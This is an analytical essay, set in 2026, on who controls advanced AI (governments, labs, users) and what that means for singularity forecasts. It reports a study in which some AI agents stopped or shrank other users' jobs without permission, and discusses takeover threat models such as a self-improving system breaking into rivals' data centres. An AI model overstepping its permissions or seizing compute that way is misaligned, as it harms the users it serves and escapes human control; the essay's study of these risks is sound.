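When Hegseth made his threats, Claude was the only frontier AI tool available on classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress. That helps explain why the administration, which called Anthropic a threat, also insisted that the company keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. The American military used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account of reports by Al Jazeera and Reuters.

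In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model and gave some agencies access. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on it. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Given such divisions, it is misleading to treat the state as a single actor that directs companies. During 2026 one department was trying to remove Anthropic's products while others were installing them, and the courts disagreed about which measures were legal.

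The government also depends on the companies' staff. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. These employees would have to build the Pentagon's replacement for Claude. If enough of them left, an order to their employer would produce very little. Officials also could not easily manage without the companies' data centres, since the Pentagon gets its special version of Claude through Anthropic's commercial partners.

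Competition between the labs limits the government's dependence on them. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI's quick deal supports his claim. As long as several labs are about equally good, the government can do without any one of them, while each lab still needs the government's permission. If one lab reached superintelligence well ahead of the rest, the government would have no comparable supplier and a much stronger reason to take control.

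A government that obtained a superintelligent model might need its makers much less. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a copy of Claude that is already running on the Pentagon's systems. Today that copy slowly becomes out of date, so the Pentagon has to return to a lab for the next one. A superintelligent model could do the work of the lab's researchers, including training its own successor. If it obeyed whoever held the copy, officials could direct it without the cooperation of engineers, who can now resign. The balance of power between state and company in 2026 depends partly on AI still needing many skilled people.

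### Companies and the state in China

Chinese companies have less room to refuse. A 2017 law requires organisations to support national intelligence work, and the state also has influence inside the companies. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor took a 1% stake and one of three board seats in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

Ant Group's case contrasts sharply with Anthropic's. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the financial technology company, publicly criticised China's regulators. Days later, the authorities halted Ant's share sale, which was due in two days and would have been the world's largest public offering. Ant restructured under official supervision, and Ma gave up control in 2023. Amodei also criticised his government and suffered for it, but he could sue. He won one of the two cases, and his company completed a record share sale while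 the other was pending.

China's AI labs have some independence from Beijing. Private founders started DeepSeek and Moonshot, and companies like these choose most of their own designs. Beijing can tell them what their chatbots must not say, and it can probably demand their help for military purposes more easily than Washington can demand it from American companies. It is harder to know whether Beijing would get their best work, because Chinese engineers and executives have reason to hide any reluctance.

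A government that can direct companies also can't necessarily supply what they lack. If Moonshot does lose its rented Nvidia chips, Beijing could order other Chinese firms to share theirs, but it could not quickly replace the lost capacity. Washington has no authority to tell Moonshot what to build, but it may have more influence than Beijing over how soon Moonshot releases its next model.

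## Whether a superintelligent agent for everyone would keep power with users

Engineers can limit what a company or government does with AI because they can resign. Ordinary people have a weaker form of this power because governments need their taxes and companies need them as workers and customers. Zuckerberg expects agents for everyone to create a balance of power that favours individuals. The main argument against this is that AI could make people less necessary, and an agent might not restore the influence they lose.

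### Why states and firms look after people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organisations look after people for two reasons. People bring in money, and they can threaten their leaders by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley companies did their programmers' laundry because good programmers were scarce. Governments build schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax:

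government's return on schooling = tax rate × increase in earnings − cost

If a government spends $100,000 on an education that raises someone's lifetime earnings by $500,000, and taxes those earnings at 30%, it gains $50,000. If AI does most of the work and the education adds only $100,000 to earnings, the government loses $70,000. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse. They write that parents may still want human teachers, but that nobody powerful would have a financial reason to fund the school.

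A government could still fund it because parents vote. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But pensioners paid taxes earlier and today's workers expect to retire, so pensions are only a rough guide to how a government would treat people who might never work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that people influence institutions by taking part in them. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. In the United States, about 60% of income has long gone to labour, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If AI replaced most workers, households would lose their main source of income and, with it, much of their influence as customers.

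People could lose power without anyone planning it, because a firm or ministry that replaces them with cheaper and faster machines gains an advantage over those that don't. Training each AI to follow instructions would not prevent this, because many instructions would come from the same firms and ministries. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi expects humanity to lose control even if every AI is aligned to its user, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more decisions.

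Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds would replace people's lost wages but not their lost influence. *Position* (2026) urges governments to pass a "token tax" on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government funded by taxes on AI would depend less on its citizens, while they would depend more on it.

### What an agent does for its user's wages

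Zuckerberg's answer is that personal agents will make people more capable and help them find new work. Whether this raises their pay depends on what the agent could do without them. Leaving aside the cost of the agent:

most an employer would pay = output of worker and agent together − output of agent alone

Suppose a designer and her agent produce $150,000 of work a year, and the agent alone would produce $30,000. Her employer would pay her up to $120,000. If a better agent could produce $190,000 alone and $200,000 with her help, the pair would produce more, but her employer would pay her at most $10,000. Drago and Laine expect AI to reach a point where human involvement makes the work slower and worse, and then her employer would pay her nothing.

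Starting her own business might not help, because her customers could ask their own agents for the design. If scarce compute goes to inventions first, as Zuckerberg expects, some existing jobs could survive. But as compute got cheaper, people would have to accept lower wages to compete.

Owning the machines would protect people better than having access to them, because the owner collects the income when an agent works alone, and a Muse subscriber only rents. Drago and Laine agree with part of Zuckerberg's remedy, since they also want AI aligned to individual users. But they consider it one measure among several, alongside stronger democratic institutions and technology that keeps people economically useful.

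### How much oil states can tell us

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals. A government that gets its money from these resources has less need of productive taxpayers. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes a large body of research that links oil to autocracy, weak institutions and civil conflict.

Outcomes in resource-rich autocracies vary enormously, though. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Something besides oil income must therefore matter a great deal. *Position* goes too far when it says that most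 people in Oman live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the wealth when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. They put more trust in democracy. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. More generally, countries with good institutions before a discovery seem to escape the resource curse, according to other research described in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?*

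Some economists reject the political part of the resource curse theory. In *Debunking the 'curse of oil'* (2008), Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad found that resource wealth neither improves nor harms institutions. Critics also point to successes such as Botswana, Chile and Malaysia. Stevens, Lahn and Kooroshy mention these cases in *Resource Curse Revisited* (2015) but maintain that the curse is real.

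The economic part of the resource curse theory does not apply well to AI, because people who fear an intelligence curse don't expect AI to slow growth. The Belfer Center reports that growth between 1970 and 2024 was about 0.9% a year lower in countries where fuels and minerals made up half of exports. One reason is that commodity prices swing so much.

Norway is encouraging for the United States and other established democracies, but its government still depends on its people. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue, so the government needs citizens to work, and like every oil state, it needs human soldiers and officials. A government that could replace all of them with AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens than any oil state has had. The oil states therefore show that the danger is plausible and that existing institutions matter, but not how strong those institutions would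 need to be.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans as a whole would keep control of the economy. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Leaders who had solved alignment could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The paper estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

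This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose out, but it should not reassure most users. In the notes' forecast, a small fraction of people own most of the capital. A chief executive would stay powerful, but a shop assistant with a free agent would not gain the power that Zuckerberg promises.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe developments that reinforce one another, such as companies using their wealth to weaken regulation, but leave out the ones that would slow the process. People who feel they are losing influence organise, strike and vote. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that the same pressures would weaken it.

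Timing seems decisive, because workers can strike effectively while employers need them and much less effectively afterwards. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes seriously the possibility that AI will break democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very bad. That seems a reasonable description of total disempowerment, given how much people could still do to prevent it. A large shift of influence from workers to owners would require fewer things to go wrong.

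### When separate agents share a budget

Zuckerberg's balance of power also requires agents with different users to get along. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 simulated scenarios, in which several users' requests competed for something scarce. In some runs each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In others a single coordinator served everybody. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, one of five models in the study:

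| Setting | What users shared | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | An overnight AI budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Software project | Time to test changes before a release | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70% | 85% |

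In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Across all the models tested there, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The agents failed for several reasons. In the research lab, many did nothing when the group was large. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request but often checked out before reading it.

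Most of this looks like poor organisation, and Paliskara and colleagues were able to fix much of it. At the clinic, stricter instructions raised Opus 5's success rate across all scenarios from about 71% to 95%, compared with the coordinator's 84%. In the research lab, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator once an extra agent led them and ranked jobs by value. For group bookings, blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the runs that Opus 5 had previously failed.

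The experiments don't show that one agent for everybody would be safer. Their coordinator had no owner with interests of its own, but a real one might, which is why Zuckerberg wants separate agents. The results are better evidence that separate agents need common rules. Whoever sets those rules gains power over all the users, and Meta would be well placed to set them if it ran most people's agents.

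Agents may also be too similar to check one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to split between two services. They could complete eight jobs if at least six chose the first and at least two chose the second, but groups often left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste. Giving all nine the same number made results markedly worse in two of the models.

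Agents that reason alike and see the same information tend to make the same choice. A billion copies of one model could therefore share a blind spot, and would be a much weaker check than a billion people. Zuckerberg says that having several labs whose models have different values would improve the balance, and the experiment suggests that this variety might be essential.

### Equal access and unequal use

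Even if everyone used the same model, some people could run it far more than others. Suppose 200 tenants oppose a developer who wants to demolish their building. Each tenant spends $20 on compute, or $4,000 in all, while the developer spends $1 million, 250 times as much. A simple model of contests gives the tenants' chance of winning if both sides have equally good arguments:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 250^*a*)

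Here *a* measures how much extra compute helps. The chance is 50% at *a* = 0, where extra compute makes no difference, about 37% at *a* = 0.1, and 0.4% at *a* = 1. So unequal spending matters little in disputes where a modest amount of thinking finds all the good arguments, but much more in designing a drug or searching for flaws in software, where more compute can keep producing useful results.

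The developer can also put all its agents under one lead with one goal, while the tenants' agents must first agree on a goal. If separate agents cooperate as badly as the large groups in *Worse Together*, the tenants won't get the full benefit of their $4,000. They could hire a single agent to represent them all, but that would require a tenants' association, with a treasurer, a vote and members who trust one another.

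The LessWrong version of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares people to monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but humans make all the important decisions. Loyal representatives would help, but monkeys without one could lose their part of the forest, and none of the monkeys could check whether the deal was good.

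Zuckerberg's own plan would also leave users with less power than the state. He wants the defenders of society, including the police and the military, always to have more power and resources than people who might do harm. This is sensible protection against criminals, but the police can't know in advance who they are, so the state would need more compute than any private group it might face, including peaceful protesters.

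### A system that outweighs all the others

Zuckerberg's own essay describes the scenario in which a balance of power would be hardest to keep. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, a lab that doesn't give its system substantial compute for self-improvement will fall behind. A self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute.

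The essay doesn't calculate the fraction, but it is easy to work out. Let *s* be the system's share of the world's compute. Everyone else has 1 − *s*. If the system gets *k* times as much from each unit, it outweighs the rest when:

*k* × *s* > 1 − *s*

*s* > 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

For *k* = 100, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. Smaller and larger gains give:

| Gain from each unit of compute | Share needed to outweigh the rest |
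|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

A frontier lab could reach 1% with a fraction of its compute. On Epoch AI's figures, 1% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or about a ninth of OpenAI's compute and about a third of xAI's.

The calculation assumes that nobody else gets the improvement. If everyone else had reached a tenfold gain, the system with a hundredfold gain would need 10 ÷ 110, or 9%, of the world's compute. Zuckerberg thinks labs copy one another's innovations within months, and open-weight models spread some of them further. More intelligence also doesn't directly bring more power, since even a brilliant system would need time to build factories or win over voters. The lead would matter most if the system could use it to stop others from catching up, for example by breaking into their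 data centres.

### Reserving most compute for people

Zuckerberg's remedy is for labs and cloud companies to build enough compute that they can use some for self-improvement, to stay competitive, and still commit "the significant majority" to people's individual goals.

A majority of the compute isn't a majority of the intelligence, however. Suppose the labs reserve 90% for users and let self-improving systems have 10%, and those systems get 100 times as much from each unit:

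users' agents = 90 × 1 = 90

self-improving systems = 10 × 100 = 1,000

Users would direct only about 8% of the total. Zuckerberg writes that people must direct most of the *intelligence*, so giving everyone an agent would keep power with users only if their agents also get most of the improvement.

Labs would have good commercial reasons to pass efficiency improvements on to users, but users would still get them later. Suppose efficiency doubles every month. With a two-month delay, the self-improving systems are four times as efficient as users' agents, and users keep the majority by 90 to 40. With a six-month delay, the systems are 64 times as efficient and outweigh users' agents by 640 to 90. The break-even delay is slightly over three months. How quickly labs release improvements could therefore matter more than how they divide their chips. This supports Zuckerberg's warning that the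 greatest danger is a lab that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself.

Zuckerberg also claims that a self-improving AI is "by definition" advancing its own goals. That doesn't follow, because such a system could do research to make models more efficient at tasks people chose. It would be safer to keep people in charge of the system's goals than to accept that nobody controls them and try to outweigh the system.

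### Who would enforce the reservation?

The essay doesn't name an enforcer. Under its proposal, labs would watch what self-improving systems are aiming at and "coordinate and adjust" if they see signs of harm. It doesn't specify how large the majority should be, who would measure it or what would happen to a lab that broke its promise. Yet Zuckerberg himself says that a lab that holds back while others don't will fall behind, which gives every lab a reason to break its promise.

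Meta's board could review the split, but Zuckerberg controls the board, and its new powers concern model releases. Cloud companies could refuse to rent machines to a tenant that uses too much of its computing for self-improvement. They know how many chips a tenant has, but not necessarily what the tenant uses them for, and Google would have to enforce any such limit on its own lab. Users could leave a company that broke its promise, but they might not find out that it had.

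A government has the best chance of enforcing the remedy, because it can punish a company and send inspectors. The White House accord covers monitoring and audits of models but sets no limit on self-improvement. Belfield's proposal that developers report how they used their chips comes closer to what enforcement would require. Inspectors would still have to decide what counts as serving people. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development, and it could argue that this work would eventually benefit every user.

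Detection also gets harder as the possible gain grows. At a hundredfold gain, inspectors would have to notice a project using a ninth of OpenAI's fleet, which seems feasible. At a thousandfold gain, the project would need only about 1% of the fleet, which a lab could easily hide among its ordinary experiments.

### A balance of power or a singleton

Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A superintelligence more powerful than everyone else might become one, and this is the outcome Zuckerberg most wants to avoid. But a world democracy could also be a singleton, as could a dictatorship or a set of global rules with the means to enforce them.

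Zuckerberg treats concentrated power as the problem, but a singleton, as Bostrom conceives it, could use such power to stop an arms race that no participant could quit on its own, or to restrain the kind of competition that favours systems interested only in growth. It might also enforce only a few rules and otherwise let people live as they liked, in which case Zuckerberg's objection about opposed values would have less force.

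The greater danger is that a bad singleton could be permanent. Bostrom himself regards a stable, repressive world government as a threat comparable to other existential risks. Drago and Laine add that even a good ruler may have a corrupt successor whom nobody could remove. Competing labs and governments also make mistakes, but when one does, the others can survive and correct the mistake.

Enforcing Zuckerberg's reservation would require some of the power he fears. An authority would need the power to inspect every large data centre and stop any lab that exceeded its limit, including labs in China. It would still fall well short of a singleton, because it would not need to control anything else, and the governments that created it could keep the right to dismiss its officials and cut its budget. But it would have to act before any lab's system became more powerful than everyone else's, because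 that lab might then be able to ignore it.

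## What each account implies for forecasts of a singularity

A household, a company and a government have very different amounts to spend on computers, so a forecast of when a singularity could happen depends on who is buying. Many forecasts assume a particular buyer, with little discussion of the choice. A forecast based on what ordinary people can afford may put the singularity decades later than one based on the largest machine anybody would fund, even if both use the same chip prices.

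### Forecasts for a buyer with $1,000

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on the human eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

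brain's processing power = 1 million × 10 × 100 × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars were already within a factor of 100 of this, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within ten years. But he doubted that anyone would use one to imitate a person, because human workers were cheap and plentiful and physicists needed the supercomputers for calculations that no other machine could do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to be powerful enough before 2030. One of his earlier forecasts had assumed a $10,000 computer, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

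Kurzweil also measured progress by what $1,000 would buy. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. He predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. For the singularity itself he chose 2045, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing:

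computing power added in a year = ($1 trillion ÷ $1,000) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations a second

He estimates that this is a billion times the power of all human brains combined. His date therefore depends on total spending on computing as well as its price, although his best-known graphs show only the price.

### What a larger budget does to the date

Someone with more money can buy a given amount of computing sooner, without waiting for the price to fall:

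head start = doublings between the two budgets × years per doubling

A billion dollars is a million times $1,000, and a million is about 2²⁰, so a buyer with $1 billion is about 20 doublings ahead of one with $1,000. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the richer buyer is about 40 years ahead. Other rates and budgets give:

| Improvement in computing per dollar | Head start with $1 million | Head start with $1 billion |
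|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 10 years | 20 years |
| Doubles every two years | 20 years | 40 years |
| Grows 30% a year | 26 years | 53 years |

The first rate is close to what Moravec saw in the late 1990s, and the last is Epoch AI's figure for AI chips. The buyer matters more when prices fall more slowly.

Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2008 and home computers to do so before 2030. The gap of some 20 years comes entirely from the price of the machine. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thought Moravec's choice of a $1,000 machine made his date too late. She expected someone to build a humanlike AI by the time it cost about $1 million, if not earlier.

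### How the older forecasts have fared

Moravec was right about supercomputers. In 2008 Roadrunner reached ten times his estimate of the brain's computing power, and the government used it for physics, as he had expected. But nobody in 2008 knew how to make such a machine think like a person, so the date when hardware becomes powerful enough is only the earliest possible date for a singularity.

Kurzweil's forecast for home computers has also been fairly accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card can perform about 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit calculations a second. His price forecast has been less accurate. The card now costs more than $4,000, and its advertised peak is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second even with the very coarse 4-bit numbers that some AI programs use, so $1,000 buys less than a tenth of the computing power he expected by 2020.

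Both comparisons depend on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knows. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec's estimate is a tenth of the lowest figure in that range, and Kurzweil's is in the middle.

Moravec's larger mistake was about who would pay. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to create one artificial person, but a company can copy a finished model and spread its cost over millions of customers. Moravec knew that software could be copied, and he expected factories to train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers. But he greatly underestimated how much computing the training would take. A home computer running at his 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 160,000 years to match the computing that went into Grok 4, and a supercomputer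 1,000 times as powerful would need about 160 years.

The forecasts of the singularity itself are still open. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level machines looked early to many people in 2005, but several current forecasts are earlier. Computing did not become as cheap as he expected, but companies have spent so much on it that he could still get the date right. Annual investment in AI is already approaching the $1 trillion that he assumed for all computing in 2045.

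### How much room the leading labs have left

A frontier lab can increase its computing by buying new chips or by taking over chips that others would have used. Epoch AI shows how long the second method could last with a simple example. Two labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

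Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five, around the start of 2031. Other large labs are growing too, so the room for that share to grow could run out sooner. If the five leading labs had 38% of the total (the low end of the likely range) at the end of 2025, the same growth rates would raise their share to about 75% by mid-2028.

After that, the leading labs could grow only about as fast as the world's total, which depends on spending and on chips:

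growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

To keep quadrupling compute every year while chips improve by 30%, the world would have to roughly triple its spending:

growth in spending = 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1

Epoch AI suggests that spending on AI chips and data centres could be about $1 trillion in 2027. If the room had already run out by then, the bill two years later would be:

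spending in 2029 = $1 trillion × 3.08² ≈ $9.5 trillion

The true figure might be lower. New compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 while the hyperscalers' spending rose by 70%, so each dollar seems to have bought nearly 60% more compute than the year before. If that improvement continued each year, spending would need to grow 2.5-fold a year and would reach just over $6 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI says only that spending would have to more than double each year.

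### Who could pay $9 trillion a year?

Consumers could not pay this directly. The total bill would be over 400 times what consumers were paying OpenAI in August 2026, or more than $1,100 a year for every person on Earth. Even if every household in rich countries bought the best subscription, the revenue would cover only a small part of the bill.

Companies could pay for continued growth in compute only if AI earned them enormously more than it does now. According to Epoch AI, capital expenditure was already consuming most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction by May 2026. Wages are the obvious source of that much money, since they make up roughly half of the world's income of more than $100 trillion. If AI did work that now earns a fifth of all wages, employers might pay $9 trillion for it. So companies seem able to keep funding the growth only if AI replaces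 workers on a huge scale, or if economic growth speeds up in the way Epoch AI thinks would be necessary.

States have paid for very large projects, but none close to this size. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American national income in their most expensive year. That share of today's economy is roughly $130 billion, so the 2029 bill would be more than 70 times as large. It would exceed the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spent in 2025. The United States devoted an even larger share of its income to the Second World War, so the sum isn't impossible, but voters would probably accept it only if they saw superintelligence as a matter of national survival.

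A government can get a larger machine more cheaply by combining machines that already exist. At the end of 2025, the five leading labs together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If compute quadruples every year, a merger like the one Aschenbrenner predicted would give the project, without any new chips, as much compute as OpenAI would take about 11 months to reach on its own.

If nobody pays for further growth, progress would slow rather than stop. Epoch AI points out that even with constant spending, the world would add chips every year, chips would keep improving and researchers could find better methods. A long slowdown would make a singularity in the 2030s less likely. But if AI systems learn to do AI research themselves before about 2029, they could make rapid progress using chips that investors have already paid for.

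### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies how fast AI might advance, now expects this to happen soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, the forecasters all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" was likely in 2027. They define this as a system that a company would rather keep, even if it lost all its human researchers, than have the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

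The main reason was an estimate by METR, which had studied Anthropic's research. METR thought the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Several simple extrapolations from this and other data suggest that the superhuman researcher will arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

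In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. Their dates have also moved before. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a takeoff during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his middle estimate for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Revising a forecast as evidence comes in is reasonable, but changes this large suggest wide uncertainty about any one date.

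In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. Between June and October, the length of research task that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. These were real tasks, which are messier than the tests forecasters usually rely on.

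Naam uses little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both could be right about different labs. AI can also greatly speed up research while failing at many complete tasks, if people give it the parts it does well. The evidence makes a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a serious possibility, though not certain enough to assume.

These forecasts also contain an assumption about who is in charge. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which means companies keep racing and governments let them.

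### Does it matter who builds it?

Some people think it makes little difference who drives frontier computing. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes. Vinge took the determinist side in 1993, arguing that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought research would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger.

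Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion from the history of prices. He found that computing power per dollar had grown fairly smoothly since about 1900, through wars and the Great Depression, as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. Whenever one technology reached its limits, another took over, so no particular company or government seemed necessary for the growth to continue.

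*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that society cannot choose to have AI that only assists workers, because AI that replaces them will be far more useful. On this view, a company can only decide whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

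History gives them some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the telephone did not depend on either man. But this shows only that someone would have invented it at about that time, not that every buyer would have funded it equally fast or that it would have made no difference who owned the network.

Moravec's own account of AI research is good evidence that buyers affect its pace. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, yet the typical AI program still ran at only about a million instructions a second. Funders had lost interest, so researchers moved from machines costing millions of dollars to ones costing a few thousand, which used up nearly all the gain. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines for publicity. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue played chess with the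 equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, about 6,000 times what ordinary AI programs had a year later. Kurzweil's price curve was smooth throughout, but it did not determine how much computing power AI researchers could use.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago accepts that technology has some momentum but rejects total determinism, arguing that people can develop some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit objects that Mechanize's argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Barnett and colleagues could reply that this has not happened yet. As Vinge would have predicted, governments did not stop the invention of nuclear weapons, but treaties and controls on uranium have helped limit them to nine countries. A ban may therefore change how many people have a technology even if it fails to prevent its invention.

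Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and check that countries comply. This would be hopeless if anyone could build a superintelligence on a $1,000 computer, but it is more plausible while the project needs a billion-dollar data centre that inspectors can find. If chips improve by 30% a year, a buyer with $1 million would catch up with today's billion-dollar buyer in about 26 years. If better methods also halve the computing required every year, it would take only about seven:

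years to catch up = log(1,000) ÷ log(1.3 × 2) ≈ 7.2

This is probably why the proposal covers research as well as chips. It also means the case for technological determinism gets stronger as powerful systems become cheaper to build.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026 Anthropic chose on its own to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

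The AI Futures Project estimated the effect on 1 December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think their model makes the effect slightly too small. Other ways of slowing down would do much more:

| Slowdown | Median effect |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
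| A lab waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Superhuman AI researcher about 2 weeks later, automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A law makes labs wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed the longer one as a law. The estimates assume that labs follow these rules throughout the takeoff. For the longer wait, they also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Waiting slows the takeoff more than delaying a single run would, because the wait recurs with each new model and keeps the newest system from helping to build the next.

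The estimate that a six-week delay gained three days of safety is weak evidence for determinism, because Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay with the models they already had. It shows that delaying one step of the work achieves little, but it doesn't show that a competitor would do the work if a company stopped altogether. A legal wait has larger effects, which suggests that it does matter who acts, because a government can impose a rule on every lab at once.

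Outsiders also cannot verify Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only the company knows when it originally planned to start, and only the company decides when it is ready. Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it was postponing the run by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, although the filing does not confirm the exact dates.

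### Timing, speed and the number of leading systems

The four accounts lead to different expectations, and states appear twice because they could speed development up or slow it down:

| Who is in charge | When | How fast | Leading systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Later than in a company race, if labs give users most of the compute | Slower | Billions of agents, but few underlying models |
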